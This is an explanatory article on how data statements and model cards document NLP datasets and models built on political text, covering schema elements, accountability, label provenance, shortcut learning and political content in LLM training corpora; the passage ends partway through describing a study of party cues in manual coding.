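# Data statements and model cards for language systems trained on political text

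## What data statements and model cards are, and who they answer to

A data statement is a structured description of a language dataset. Its author records how the texts got into the dataset, whose language they contain, who labelled them and what the data cannot support. A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a trained model. It states what the model is for, how it performed in tests and what its limits are. Both were proposed in 2018, when researchers routinely shared datasets and models with very little documentation. Surveys of two computational linguistics conferences, held in 2009 and 2015, had found that between 33 and 81 percent of papers did not name the language they studied, which always seemed to be English.

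Political text means speeches, party manifestos, news and posts about politics, and computers do several jobs with it. In stance detection, a model decides whether a text supports, opposes or is neutral towards a named target. Given the post "Nobody asked my village about the turbines" and the target "wind power", it has to pick one of the three. A political leaning classifier assigns text to a position such as left, centre or right, which a news aggregator might use to show its readers a mix. Political scientists use topic coders, which assign a policy topic to each sentence of a manifesto or speech, so that a promise of 50,000 new homes counts towards housing. A toxicity scorer estimates how likely readers are to find a comment abusive, and a newspaper might hold back comments on an election story if they score above some threshold. Large language models (LLMs), general text generators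 trained on very large collections of text, answer political questions directly, so a voter who asks which party would cut fuel duty gets a paragraph back.

Researchers designed data statements and model cards before chat systems existed, and an LLM's writing is harder to document with these forms than a classifier's labels, which can at least be compared with a human's. A paragraph written by an LLM has no single correct version to check it against.

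### The data statement, element by element

Natural language processing (NLP) is the branch of computing that deals with human language. In *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (2018), Bender and Friedman proposed that every paper presenting a language dataset, and the documentation of every system trained on one, should include a data statement. They took the idea from psychology and medicine, where researchers have to report who took part in a study so that readers can judge who the results apply to.

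Data statements were proposed mainly to address bias, meaning systematic and unfair discrimination by a computer system. Pre-existing bias comes from society and enters through the speakers' language. Technical bias follows from design choices that look neutral. Emergent bias appears when people use a system in a setting it wasn't built for, which can happen in many ways with political text. For example, a classifier of political leaning that learned the word "liberal" from American news will misplace the Liberal Party of Australia, which is on the right.

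Suppose a research group has collected ten years of speeches from a national parliament and labelled each by policy topic. Under the nine-element 2018 schema, the group would start with the *curation rationale*, explaining which texts it included, which it later cut, and why. If it dropped short interventions, it should say so, since a model trained on the remaining text may do badly on heckling. In Bender and Friedman's example, a set of tweets labelled for hate speech, the search terms largely determined which kinds of hate speech the data contained. For *language variety*, the group would give a standard code, such as en-US, and a prose description.

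*Speaker demographic* describes the people who spoke or wrote the text. It includes their number, age, gender, race or ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status, and whether any have disordered speech. Public records supply much of this for members of parliament, but almost none of it exists for anonymous posts, and Bender and Friedman advise recording that it is missing. *Annotator demographic* includes much the same information about the annotators, who label the text, and whoever wrote their instructions, as well as their relevant training.

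*Speech situation* covers the time and place, whether the language was spoken or written, scripted or spontaneous, live or delayed, and the intended audience. The same transcript may contain a minister's prepared statement and the shouting that follows it. *Text characteristics* covers genre and topic. *Recording quality* applies to audio and video. *Other* covers anything else, such as a description of the curators, who chose the texts. Provenance is the record of where text and labels came from and what people did to them. The *provenance appendix* holds the data statements of any older datasets included in the new one.

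The list includes neither party membership nor the annotators' political views, so a group documenting political text has to think of adding them itself.

The full data statement accompanies the dataset. Papers that use theData include a summary of 60 to 100 words and a pointer to the full version. Bender and Friedman estimate that writing takes two to three hours once the information is available, but that information can be hard to get if nobody questioned the annotators at the time.

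Version 2 of the data statement format came out of an attempt to get people to use data statements. McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) recount in *Data Statements* that they ran an online workshop over three days in May 2020 with 38 practitioners from 16 countries, who brought 29 datasets. Participants worked in small groups, with one person drafting and another interviewing them about the data. The organisers then compared the result with a rival format and published version 2 in 2021. It had fifteen elements, seven of them new, and merged the old elements on speech situation and text characteristics into one.

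Some changes came from watching people misuse the form. Participants put general introductions into the curation rationale because it came first, so the organisers added a header and a summary before it. Participants also used "recording quality" for scanning errors, unreliable platform interfaces and dead links, so the organisers broadened the element and renamed it *capture quality*. The broader element suits political text well, since old manifestos survive as scans and politicians delete posts. Several people asked for data statements to be generated automatically, but McMillan-Major and colleagues declined, arguing that a useful statement requires its author to think about the data.

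McMillan-Major and Bender set out version 3 of the data statement, which has seventeen elements, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (2024). This version turns the statement into a planning tool to draft before collecting any data, and gives the communities whose language is in the data a part in both collecting and documenting it. It also replaces "speakers" with "language users" to include people who sign. The table lists everything the two revisions added.

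| New element | Version | What the author records |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 2 | Title, people responsible, and version numbers for both the dataset and the statement |
| Executive summary | 2 | Purpose, language varieties and size, in 60 to 100 words |
| Preprocessing and data formatting | 2 | Changes to the raw text, and the tools that made them |
| Limitations | 2 | Problems that the curators met and did not fully solve |
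| Metadata | 2 | Links to the annotators' instructions, and figures for how far annotators agreed |
| Disclosure and ethical review | 2 | Funders, conflicts of interest, consent, ethics approval |
| Glossary | 2 | Meanings of terms that an outsider would not know |
| Distribution | 3 | Who may have the data, under what licence, for which uses |
| Maintenance | 3 | Who looks after the data, where to report errors, how long the data will be kept |

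For political text, the entry on funders may matter as much as any other. Readers have reason to treat a dataset labelled for political leaning differently if a party foundation paid for it rather than a research council, even if every label is identical.

Datasheets for datasets, which Gebru and colleagues also proposed in 2018, put comparable questions to datasets of every kind, including images and tables.

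### The nine sections of a model card

A data statement covers only the data, while a model card covers what a model does after training on it. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), by a team mostly at Google, proposed the model card as a record of one to two pages.

The card opens with *model details*: who built the model and when, its version, type and licence, and where to send complaints. *Intended use* lists the uses and users the developers had in mind, and the out-of-scope uses, for which nobody built or tested the model. Mitchell and colleagues compare the out-of-scope uses to the warning labels on toys. The developer of a model that codes manifestos by topic might write that it is not for tweets.

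Developers list under *factors* whatever could make performance vary, such as the group of people concerned, the instrument that captured the input, or the environment the model runs in. They should name both the factors they expect to matter and those they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. For a stance detector, the obvious factors are party, country and period. A developer with test data for only one country would have to say so here.

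*Metrics* covers the performance measures chosen and any threshold above which the model acts. For classifiers, Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting four error rates. A made-up example shows why one rate is not enough. Of 1,000 comments by supporters of one party, 100 are toxic, and a model flags 90 of these and 45 of the 900 harmless ones.

- The false-positive rate, the share of harmless comments that the model wrongly flags, is 45/900, or 5 percent.
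- The false-negative rate, the share of toxic comments that it misses, is 10/100, or 10 percent.
- The false discovery rate, the share of flagged comments that are harmless, is 45/135, or 33 percent.
- The false omission rate, the share of unflagged comments that are toxic, is 10/865, or about 1 percent.

A platform could truthfully advertise the 5 percent, but the party's supporters would be more likely to notice that one removal in three was a mistake. Mitchell and colleagues make a similar point about surveillance, where the people operating a system want few misses while those being watched want few false alarms. They ask developers to explain which errors they prioritized reducing.

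*Evaluation data* and *training data* are separate sections with different requirements. Developers should describe the test sets, explain why they chose them, and include some that outsiders can obtain. Mitchell and colleagues accept that a company may refuse to describe its training data, and in that case ask only for basic facts about how groups are distributed in it. *Quantitative analyses* presents a disaggregated evaluation, which reports results separately for each group and for combinations such as women of one party. *Ethical considerations* covers sensitive data, foreseeable harms and what the developers did about them. *Caveats and recommendations* covers any remaining concerns, including groups missing from the tests.

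### Where the two documents meet

Mitchell and colleagues expected model cards to accompany data statements or similar documentation, and left the facts about annotators (who they were, their instructions, their pay and how much they agreed) to that documentation. A model card on its own can therefore give the accuracy of a classifier of political leaning as 90 percent without identifying who decided what counted as correct.

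| Question about a political system | Data statement | Model card |
|---|---|---|
| Why these texts? | Curation rationale | Brief, for test data; optional for training data |
| Who decided what counts as left-wing or toxic? | Annotator demographic; metadata | Left to the data documentation |
| From which period and setting does the text come? | Speech situation | Factors, if the developers tested for it |
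| What may people use it for? | Distribution (version 3), for the data | Intended use, for the model |
| How often is it wrong, and about whom? | Not covered | Metrics; quantitative analyses |
| Who answers questions and complaints? | Maintenance (version 3) | Model details |

This documentation is weakest on training data. The model card format allows developers to give only a summary, and a data statement exists only if somebody wrote one. With enough effort, a developer could write a full statement for a topic coder trained on a few thousand labelled sentences. But an LLM's training text includes a good part of the public web, so a full account of its speakers and situations isn't feasible, and a statement could at best describe sources and filters.

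### Accountability, and a chain to test

Data statements and model cards are both meant partly to help people challenge what a system does to them. Bender and Friedman argue from due process in American law, which entitles people to understand and contest a government decision that takes away their liberty or property. They reason that people lose the means to contest such a decision if an automated system made or supported it and nobody documented the system's data. Mitchell and colleagues intend model cards partly for the people a model affects, who might use a card to seek a remedy.

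These are hopes about accountability, a word that people use loosely. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), which asks whether the European Union's institutions have too little of it, defines it narrowly as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. A forum can be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a professional body or a single journalist. The consequences can be formal, such as a fine, or informal, such as bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself. For example, an ombudsman who can only make recommendations may still get results through parliament. But Bovens holds that if there is no possibility of consequences, the actor is merely providing information.

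He says explicitly that transparency does not amount to accountability, because publishing something does not mean that any particular body will examine it. By that standard, publishing a model card on a company's website does not make the developer accountable. The developer chose to write the card, addressed it to nobody in particular and need not answer questions about it. The same card becomes part of an accountability relation if a ministry requires it before buying the system and can cancel the contract if the card turns out to be false.

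Bovens divides the process into informing, questioning and judging. Applied to documents about political text systems, his stages yield five things to look for:

1. Somebody writes the document.
2. The document is accurate.
3. Somebody with a decision to make reads it.
4. The reader decides differently because of it, for example by choosing another dataset or refusing to deploy the model.
5. Somebody affected, or acting for them, uses it to challenge the system before a forum.

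To inform anyone, a data statement or model card must be written and accurate, and people must at least read it before they can raise questions. It can have consequences by changing a decision or by prompting a challenge, and it need not do both to be worth producing.

The chain is a simplification, and real cases can skip steps. A team that drafts its data statement early may notice that all its annotators come from one city, and may hire others from elsewhere before any outsider reads the statement. Bovens allows for this kind of anticipation, and version 3 encourages it. Even a false document can help a challenger, who can hold the developer to what it says.

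Neither founding paper offers evidence for the later links. Bender and Friedman showed that data statements can be written by writing two, and acknowledged that nobody could test the benefits before the practice had spread. Their closest example to a real case is a program that rated reviews of Mexican restaurants too low for their star ratings. Knowing that the program's word associations came from general web text was key to explaining the error. They also imagined a failure in 2026, in which their professional association moves to make standardised data statements compulsory and researchers then reuse old datasets because they can copy the accompanying statements. At the second link, Mitchell and colleagues conceded that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it. They doubted that standards could soon prevent misleading cards, and wanted outside audits as well.

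### Why political text is a special case

Much of this would also apply to a system that sorts restaurant reviews, but political text is harder to document, for reasons involving labels, the passage of time and the law.

Whether a call for lower immigration is "right-wing", or an insult aimed at a minister is "toxic", is itself a political question, and the side that loses under a given answer has grounds to object. People who label verbs and nouns seldom disagree over principle in this way. Bender and Friedman observe that annotators' "social address" shapes how they perceive what they label. They were thinking of language and background, but the point applies more strongly when annotators have political views about the text. For race and gender, where the true category is also open to argument, Mitchell and colleagues offer a useful rule that labels should either be ones people chose for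 themselves or be clearly marked as someone else's perception. The same rule would distinguish a politician who calls herself a centrist from one whom three annotators placed in the centre. Many political datasets have neither kind of label and rely instead on inherited labels, which their makers copy from something other than a reading of the text, such as the speaker's party.

Events also change what words mean. "I support Remain" was a voting intention in Britain in early 2016, but by 2021 it described a lost cause. A stance detector trained on the earlier posts has an emergent bias, which comes from the passage of time rather than from its design. McMillan-Major and Bender ask for the dates when people produced the text, curators collected it and annotators labelled it. These dates hardly matter for restaurant reviews, but if someone labelled a 2014 speech in 2024, a reader needs to know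 whether the label reflects what the speaker meant then or how the speech sounds now.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) puts political opinions in the same protected class as health and religion. Article 9 (*Processing of special categories of personal data*) prohibits processing personal data that reveal them, unless an exception applies. The first exception is explicit consent, and *GDPR Article 9*, a summary by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, lists others, including research and data that are manifestly public. A member of parliament's speech in the chamber is an easy case, but a citizen's post in a small local group is harder. Attaching a stance label to that citizen's name in a dataset seems to be just what Article 9 is meant to prohibit.

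The rule also affects the documentation, because a reader judging a set of leaning labels would want to know the annotators' politics, which is protected information. Bender and Friedman foresaw a general conflict between detail and privacy and suggested asking speakers and annotators for permission. McMillan-Major and Bender advise reporting such facts for the dataset as a whole, and as ranges where the group is small, though with three annotators even a range may identify someone.

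The law may change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on amending the data rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), the governments want to let companies train AI on personal data where they have a "legitimate interest", and to give people a right to object. Parliament expects to settle its position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow. A Council of the EU paper describes a European Commission proposal to lift the Article 9 prohibition on processing sensitive data for AI development where the developer does not aim to process such data but some remains in the dataset.

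That wording would probably help the developer of a general LLM, whose web text contains political opinions by accident. It would do little for someone who deliberately collects political opinions to build a stance or leaning dataset. If they write an honest curation rationale, they will have documented that the exception does not apply.

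## Recording where political text came from

People who build a political dataset choose where to look, what to search for and what to discard. Each choice changes what a model can learn from the data, but few are visible in the finished files. Suppose a team collects news articles and public posts about rent control before a city election, and a year later another team trains a stance detector on them. Unless the first team recorded its choices, the second cannot tell which texts are missing or why.

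### Access and search terms

The record should start with who supplied the text and on what terms, because terms of access often shape the data. Braghieri, Eichmeyer and colleagues (2026), in *Article-Level Slant and Polarization of News Consumption on Social Media*, matched about a million political news articles from American outlets with a dataset of Facebook activity that Meta, Facebook's owner, shares with academics. The dataset covers only links that people had publicly shared at least 100 times, and it included just 22 percent of the articles. They also found that extreme articles were four times more likely than moderate ones to circulate widely on Facebook. Anyone who used the dataset without knowing about the threshold would think the news more extreme than it is.

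Terms of access also determine whether others can rebuild a dataset. Twitter ended free access for researchers in 2023, so most people can no longer rebuild much of a Twitter dataset from post IDs and a download script. McMillan-Major and Bender ask for links to licences and terms of use. They also ask teams that build on an older dataset to check that the original consent covers the new use.

Search terms can bias a dataset before anyone labels it. Americans who oppose the federal tax on inheritances often call it the "death tax", while its defenders say "estate tax". A team that searches for only one of these phrases will collect text mostly from one side of the argument, and a stance detector trained on that text will have seen few examples from the other. McMillan-Major and Bender ask curators to list their keywords and filters and explain why they chose each.

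The same goes for choices made by hand. *MBIC* (2021), which presents a dataset of 1,700 sentences for detecting biased wording in news, reports choosing eight outlets, searching by keyword within a set period, and then picking out sentences with examples of bias. A reader who knows this will not mistake the share of biased sentences in the dataset for the share in ordinary news.

### Dates and the political calendar

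*The POLUSA Dataset* (2020) describes 0.9 million American news articles published between January 2017 and August 2019. Nearly all of that period falls in Donald Trump's first term, when attacks on the president came mostly from the left. A political leaning classifier trained on these articles could learn to treat criticism of the president as left-wing, and would then confuse left and right in many articles published after Joe Biden took office in January 2021. Because the paper gives the dates, users can anticipate this problem rather than just seeing accuracy fall.

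In the last week before an election, posts fill up with slogans, candidates' names and appeals to vote, most of which disappear the day after. Version 3 of the data statement includes dates but not the political calendar. Curators of political text should add one that lists who held office and any elections or changes of government during the period covered.

### From raw text to release

The filters used to select text make mistakes. Braghieri and colleagues downloaded 3.27 million articles from news sites, and a classifier kept the 1.05 million it judged to be about politics and public affairs. In tests it found 90 percent of the political articles and rejected 97 percent of the rest. Those rates imply that it missed roughly 110,000 political articles and wrongly kept 65,000 others, and a user can decide whether that matters. Braghieri and colleagues also left out ten outlets, among them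 the *Wall Street Journal*, Daily Kos and the Daily Wire, because their software seemed not to capture the full text. Without that explanation, the omissions would look like an editorial choice.

Duplicates are common in news because many outlets print the same agency report. If one copy lands in the training data and another in the test data, the model is tested on text it was trained on, which can inflate its score. If articles are labeled by outlet, the same report can also be labeled both "left" and "right". *The POLUSA Dataset* removes near-duplicates, which solves both problems. But if 400 supporters post the same text from a party's template, removing duplicates leaves a single post and hides the campaign, so curators should record how many copies they removed.

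Posts also disappear after collection. Platform rules have often let researchers share only the identifiers of posts, so each new user of a dataset must download the posts again and gets only those that remain. The losses are unlikely to be random, since moderators remove abuse, platforms suspend accounts and candidates delete posts after a defeat. Two teams using the same dataset can therefore train on different text, and the later team's version is probably milder. Recording the number of posts at each download would show how many had been lost. Keeping deleted posts is also a problem, because someone who deletes a political opinion may well want it gone. McMillan-Major and Bender recommend a procedure for removal requests and, for datasets that someone actively maintains, a licence that stops others from hosting outdated copies.

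Translation can change the political meaning of a text. Few German politicians would attack the *Sozialstaat*, but the usual English translation is "welfare state", and in American politics "welfare" is often a term of abuse. A stance detector trained on the translation may find hostility that the speaker never expressed. McMillan-Major and Bender count translators among the annotators and ask for a description of both languages. For machine translation, the curators should name the software and its version.

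Finally, many datasets are built from older ones. Under the guide, a data statement needs to cover only the dataset's immediate sources. If C came from B and B came from A, C's statement covers B. The statement should include enough detail to remain useful if the links break. This works as long as the makers of B documented A. If they didn't, users of C can't trace the errors it inherited from A.

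### Labels copied from outlets and parties

The most common way to label political text in bulk is to inherit labels from its source. A team can label a million texts in an afternoon by giving each article its outlet's rating or treating each speaker's party as an ideology.

A data statement that says only "left-leaning outlet" could mean any of three things, depending on how the outlet was rated. According to AllSides' *Editorial Philosophy*, reviewers at this American media-rating company make a "subjective determination" of where an outlet belongs on a scale from −6 (left) to +6 (right). The company combines their view with blind surveys, community feedback and outside research. Ad Fontes Media, a rival, calculates an outlet's score from ratings of its individual articles and shows. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) uses a third method, which ignores content. It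 relies on scores from −1 to +1 that reflect whether Democrats or Republicans share links to a site, and counts anything between −0.33 and 0.33 as the centre. *Publishing patterns reflect political polarization in news media* (2021) acknowledges that a similar measure reflects the audience's perspective and is not an objective measure of coverage.

*Echo Chambers on Social Media* (2020) gives a better record of where its labels came from. Its ratings came from the website Media Bias/Fact Check in June 2019. Of the 2,190 outlets, 1,722 had a clear political label. The researchers classified the other 468 themselves from the site's descriptions, so readers can check those classifications against the descriptions.

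*Modeling Political Orientation of Social Media Posts* (2023) uses AllSides ratings of news sites to assign a political leaning to social media posts. If each post gets the rating of the site it links to, someone who shares a Fox News story to mock it counts as right-wing.

Even a good outlet rating can be a poor guide to a single article. Braghieri and colleagues trained an LLM on expert ratings of articles and used it to rate their million articles. They found that about 70 percent of the variation in slant was within outlets rather than between them. *Context in Informational Bias Detection* (2020) reports that a human annotator placed many articles from each of Fox News, the *New York Times* and HuffPost in the centre. Ganguly, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2020), in *Empirical Evaluation of Three Common Assumptions in Building Political Media Bias Datasets*, warn that articles may not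 follow their outlet's leaning, and that an outlet's leaning may vary by topic.

Outlets do affect the slant of their articles. *Journalist Ideology and the Production of News* (2026) reports that journalists who changed employers closed about 77 percent of the gap in average slant between the old outlet and the new one. An outlet's rating is therefore reasonable evidence of the average slant of its articles, and a study that compares outlets may need nothing more. But using the rating as the correct label for each article causes errors, because individual articles can differ from the outlet's average.

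Party labels have the same weakness. A member of parliament who rebels against the party, or who speaks about library opening hours, is still labelled with the party's position.

### What the model learns instead

Baly, Da San Martino and colleagues (2020), in *We Can Detect Your Bias*, tested what happens when a model trains on article labels that nearly always match the outlet's own rating. They took 34,737 articles from 73 outlets, with labels from AllSides, and removed the names of authors and outlets. The label differed from the outlet's rating in 1,080 articles (3.11 percent), so a program that understood no politics would be right 97 percent of the time if it recognised the outlet and looked up its rating.

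Baly and colleagues then trained BERT, a language model from 2018, in two ways and tested both versions on the same 1,200 articles from 12 outlets. The version trained on other articles from those outlets labelled 79.8 percent of the test articles correctly. Without such articles in training, accuracy fell to 36.8 percent, which is worse than always guessing the most common label (41.7 percent). Baly and colleagues also had BERT predict the outlet, and it picked the right one of 73 in 80 percent of cases, so deleting the names had evidently not hidden the house style.

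The researchers recovered some of the lost accuracy by training on sets of three articles. Two shared a leaning but came from different outlets, while the third came from the same outlet as one of them but had a different leaning. The model had to treat the two with the same leaning as the more similar pair. This raised accuracy on unfamiliar outlets to 51.4 percent. Adding the Twitter biographies of each outlet's followers raised it to 72 percent, but the biographies alone gave 62.7 percent. A model card that presented the 72 percent as skill at reading articles would be misleading, since much of it comes from knowing who follows the outlet.

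Party labels offer an even easier shortcut. If a sentence in a party platform begins "Democrats believe", a model can classify it from those words alone. Politicians' posts are full of party names, slogans and campaign hashtags, which ordinary people use less. *Political Leaning and Politicalness Classification of Texts* (Volf and Simko, 2025) cites Cohen and Ruths, who found that classifiers with over 90 percent accuracy on tweets by politicians and politically vocal users reached barely 65 percent on regular users. The shortcut may not explain the whole drop, because ordinary users are also vaguer about politics. A developer can check for the shortcut by deleting party and candidate names from the test texts and measuring how far accuracy falls.

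### Twelve datasets and a great many recipes

Volf and Simko wanted a classifier of political leaning that would work on any kind of text. They searched three data-sharing platforms (Hugging Face, Kaggle and Zenodo) for "politic" and found 12 datasets with usable labels, all in English and about the United States. Seven were news collections with AllSides ratings. Three were labelled by the speaker's political allegiance: tweets by members of the two main parties, party platforms, and blurbs for podcasts with a known allegiance. The last two contained left- or right-wing statements that OpenAI's GPT-4 had written on request. Volf and Simko converted all the labels to left, centre and right, although some datasets had no centre class.

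By their account, two of the seven news collections have a label for each article, and the other five inherit the outlet's. They consider this acceptable because Baly and colleagues had found a mismatch of only 3.11 percent. That figure can't justify that choice. Baly and colleagues say the article labels came from blind surveys, editorial reviews and community feedback, which AllSides describes as its methods for rating outlets. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) lists the same dataset among those that infer an article's label from its source. If that is right, the 3.11 percent doesn't measure how often an independent reader would disagree with the outlet's rating.

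Selection is also a problem. The articles came from AllSides' news roundups, and AllSides tries not to let a single outlier represent a whole side of the media, so these articles will match their outlet's rating more often than articles from a bulk download would. One sentence in the original documentation, stating who labelled the articles and whether the labellers could see the outlet's name, would have resolved most of this uncertainty.

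Volf and Simko also needed to filter out texts that weren't about politics. To test models on this task, they combined 18 more datasets, from film reviews to textbooks, and labeled every text in their 12 datasets on political leaning as political. The best existing model did well on every dataset except a set of news articles from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Every article in that set was labeled political, so the model's accuracy of 33 percent means it judged two thirds of them non-political. Volf and Simko looked at the rejected articles and confirmed that most were non-political.

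Only 32 percent of the 3.27 million articles that Braghieri and colleagues downloaded from news sites were about politics. News sites also publish recipes, match reports and film gossip, and these articles had inherited left-wing or right-wing labels too.

Volf and Simko kept the dataset because it was large and had a centre class, and removed only the articles that the model classified as non-political with a confidence above 0.99. They set this threshold to avoid removing political articles by mistake. But they report that the model's confidence exceeds 0.99 in 90 percent of all cases, so the threshold can't have protected many.

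Volf and Simko also found overlaps by checking whether a 50-character passage from the middle of one text appeared in another dataset. Two of the news collections shared 5,132 articles, four fifths of the smaller one, and both overlapped with the articles of Baly and colleagues. A developer who trained on one of the three and tested on another would have reported good results on supposedly new data that included articles from the training set. For this reason, they left the two smaller sets out of their main tests.

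Those tests used the F1 score, which combines the share of a model's labels that are right with the share of each class's texts that it finds. Volf and Simko's final model averages 87 out of 100, but on unused portions of the datasets it trained on. To simulate unfamiliar text, they also trained models on all the datasets except one and tested them on the one left out, and the best type of model averaged 66. Some of the left-out datasets have only two classes, which makes guessing easier. On the five with a centre class, the average is 50, while blind guessing would score about 33. For somebody with new text to classify, the 50 is more useful than the 87. Volf and Simko acknowledge that they haven't checked whether their models learned the outlets' styles.

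### A corpus with a better record

ParlaMint, a collection of parliamentary transcripts that researchers across Europe maintain in a common format, avoids many of these problems. Version 4.0 covers 29 national and regional parliaments, mostly from 2015 to mid-2022, and contains more than a billion words. Each speech has a date, a speaker and the speaker's role, so a user can separate the chair's procedural remarks from the debate. The files record which parties were in government and which in opposition, and mark the speeches made after the outbreak of Covid-19 and after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They also keep the transcribers' notes on applause, interruptions and gaps. A machine translation into English is available as a separate version.

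ParlaMint includes left-right positions, taken partly from Wikipedia and partly from a survey of experts. It records them, with their source, in the party's entry rather than with the speech. A user can still label speeches with their party's position, but has to do so knowingly. For the Manifesto Project's topic labels, trained coders read election manifestos, divide them into short statements and give each one a category from a published handbook, so no topic label is inherited.

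Both projects have advantages over a collection of social media posts because parliaments and parties publish their words officially, under their own names, and want people to read them. However, official transcripts are less complete than they look, because editors usually tidy up what members said.

### Corpora too large to read

Nobody could prepare an LLM's training data with this care. Developers first train a model on an enormous collection of mostly web text (pre-training), then on a much smaller set of example conversations and preferred answers (post-training). Ceron and colleagues estimated the political content of both kinds of data for three families of open models, OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia. They took random samples from five corpora and used all of a sixth, excluding non-English text from all six and collections of code and mathematics from the five they sampled. Two mid-sized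 LLMs then labelled every document as left, right or neutral. If only one model labelled a document left or right, the researchers used that label. If one model chose left and the other right, they used the label from a designated model.

| Corpus | Used for | Left | Right | Left-to-right ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | Pre-training OLMo 3 | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 (1.73–1.82) |
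| Dolmino 3 | Later pre-training, OLMo 3 | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 (1.59–1.73) |
| RefinedWeb | Pre-training Falcon2 | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 (2.17–2.38) |
| The Pile | Pre-training Pythia | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 (2.45–2.66) |
| SFT mix | Post-training OLMo 3 on example answers | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 (5.75–6.90) |
| DPO mix | Post-training OLMo 3 on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 (4.17–4.80) |

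Over 93 percent of each corpus is neutral, and left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every corpus. The narrow intervals account for sampling error but not for the classifier's mistakes. On news articles labelled by people, the classifier found 59 percent of the left-leaning articles and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones, which suggests that the true imbalance may be larger. It also labelled 14 percent of the neutral articles as left- or right-leaning. Its error rate on neutral web pages must be lower, since it flagged at most 6 percent of any corpus as partisan. But if it wrongly flagged even 1 percent of the neutral documents in the SFT mix, those errors would make up more than a third of the documents it called partisan there. Ceron and colleagues also tested the classifier on documents from pre-training data, but none of these were neutral, so the test can't be used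 to estimate how often it mislabels neutral documents.

They also used provenance as a check, looking up whether the web addresses of documents the classifier had labeled partisan belonged to left- or right-leaning news outlets. Between 80 and 86 percent of the matches were with left-leaning outlets. This is weaker support than it seems, because 74 of the 94 outlets on their list, or 79 percent, counted as left-leaning. They could run the check on only three of the six corpora. The source addresses had been dropped from the other three, so nobody else can run it on those files either.

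Ceron and colleagues then compared the data with the models' behaviour. They gave each model 239 policy statements from European voting-advice websites, in 72 wordings and 30 times per wording, and worked out how far the model supported or opposed eight broad policies, such as a larger welfare state or stricter limits on migration. Another LLM scored the training documents on the same eight policies. The models' positions closely matched those in the documents, with an average correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). For Pythia, which often failed to give a valid answer, the correlation was 0.66 and not statistically significant.

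Ceron and colleagues state that this match doesn't prove the data caused the opinions. They also found that the four pre-training corpora have almost the same profile on the eight policies, with an average correlation of 0.96, so a model would resemble another model's training data about as closely as its own. A developer can report the match, but has no basis for promising that removing some left-leaning text would move the model's answers towards the centre.

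McMillan-Major and Bender regard the curation rationale as especially important for datasets too large to inspect by hand. Besides the sources and filters, the developer can record the dates of collection and the reasons for each filter, which goes further than the summary that EU law requires of providers. Claims about political content have to come from a sample. For Dolma 3, an honest entry could read:

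The estimate comes from a random sample of 473,837 English documents, excluding code and mathematics. A classifier marked 3.8 percent of them as left-leaning and 2.2 percent as right-leaning. In tests on news articles, it found 59 percent of the left-leaning ones and 75 percent of the right-leaning ones. Its error rate on neutral web pages is unknown. Nobody has read the corpus, and most documents have no known author.

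A sample is weak evidence that something is absent from a corpus. If none of the 473,837 sampled documents mentioned a particular small party, the developer could be 95 percent confident that fewer than about six documents in a million did. A corpus of a billion documents could still contain about 6,000 that mentioned the party, and the developer wouldn't know whether they were the party's own leaflets or its opponents' attacks.

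## Describing the people who labelled the text

Labels not copied from an outlet or a party usually come from people who read the text. The 2018 schema did not list these annotators' politics among the details to report, and version 3 still doesn't, although McMillan-Major and Bender added the number of annotators and how well they know the language of the data. They also ask authors to use categories that suit the place and culture, which could include politics. But a team that reports only the listed details can describe its annotators thoroughly and still omit their politics, which readers of political labels are most likely to ask about.

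### Sixteen experts and 1,065 strangers

The first example of a data statement covered some political text, more or less by accident. Bender and Friedman wrote it for about 19,000 tweets that Waseem and Hovy had collected to study automatic hate speech detection. Waseem and Hovy asked members of feminist Facebook groups for search terms, found more by reading the tweets these terms returned, and added others by intuition. The final 17 terms included racial and sexist slurs, the word "immigrant", phrases linking Muslims or Arabs to terrorism, hashtags from arguments over feminism, accusations of playing the "race card", and the abbreviation of an Australian cooking show. The researchers also collected the timelines of some people who used the terms a lot. As a result, 23 percent of the tweets are reactions to the cooking show, and the racist tweets are mostly about Islam.

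Two groups of people labelled the tweets. Waseem chose 16 experts for their attitudes to intersectional feminism, which is concerned with how sexism, racism and other disadvantages combine. He wanted to know whether an annotator's understanding of hate speech would change the labels and the classifiers trained on them. The experts were 13 women and 3 men between 20 and 40. Eleven were white Europeans, and 12 had Danish as their only native language. They had learned critical race theory and gender studies through years of activism and their own reading. The other group was 1,065 crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online. The statement lists their countries of residence, mainly in Europe and the Americas, and adds that no further information is available.

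The entry on the experts gives enough detail for a reader who thinks mocking feminists is rude but not hateful to object that the experts' "training" is a political position. The statement has no comparable information about the crowdworkers, so their politics are unknown. It also does not describe who wrote the instructions, although the schema asks for that, or show how often annotators disagreed and whose label was kept. Bender and Friedman wrote the statement in 2018 from conversations with Waseem, more than two years after the tweets were collected, and by then it was too late to question the crowdworkers.

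### Judging the party instead of the sentence

Annotators' expectations of each party can influence their labels even when they don't favour their own side. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer (2017), in *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts*, tested this with ten annotators and 200 statements on immigration from Austrian election manifestos. They removed anything that identified the party, then inserted either a randomly chosen party name or none. One annotator might read "We Greens stand for a modern and objective immigration policy", while another read the same sentence with the name of the far-right Freedom Party. Annotators labelled each statement's position on immigration as positive, negative, or "neutral or unclear".

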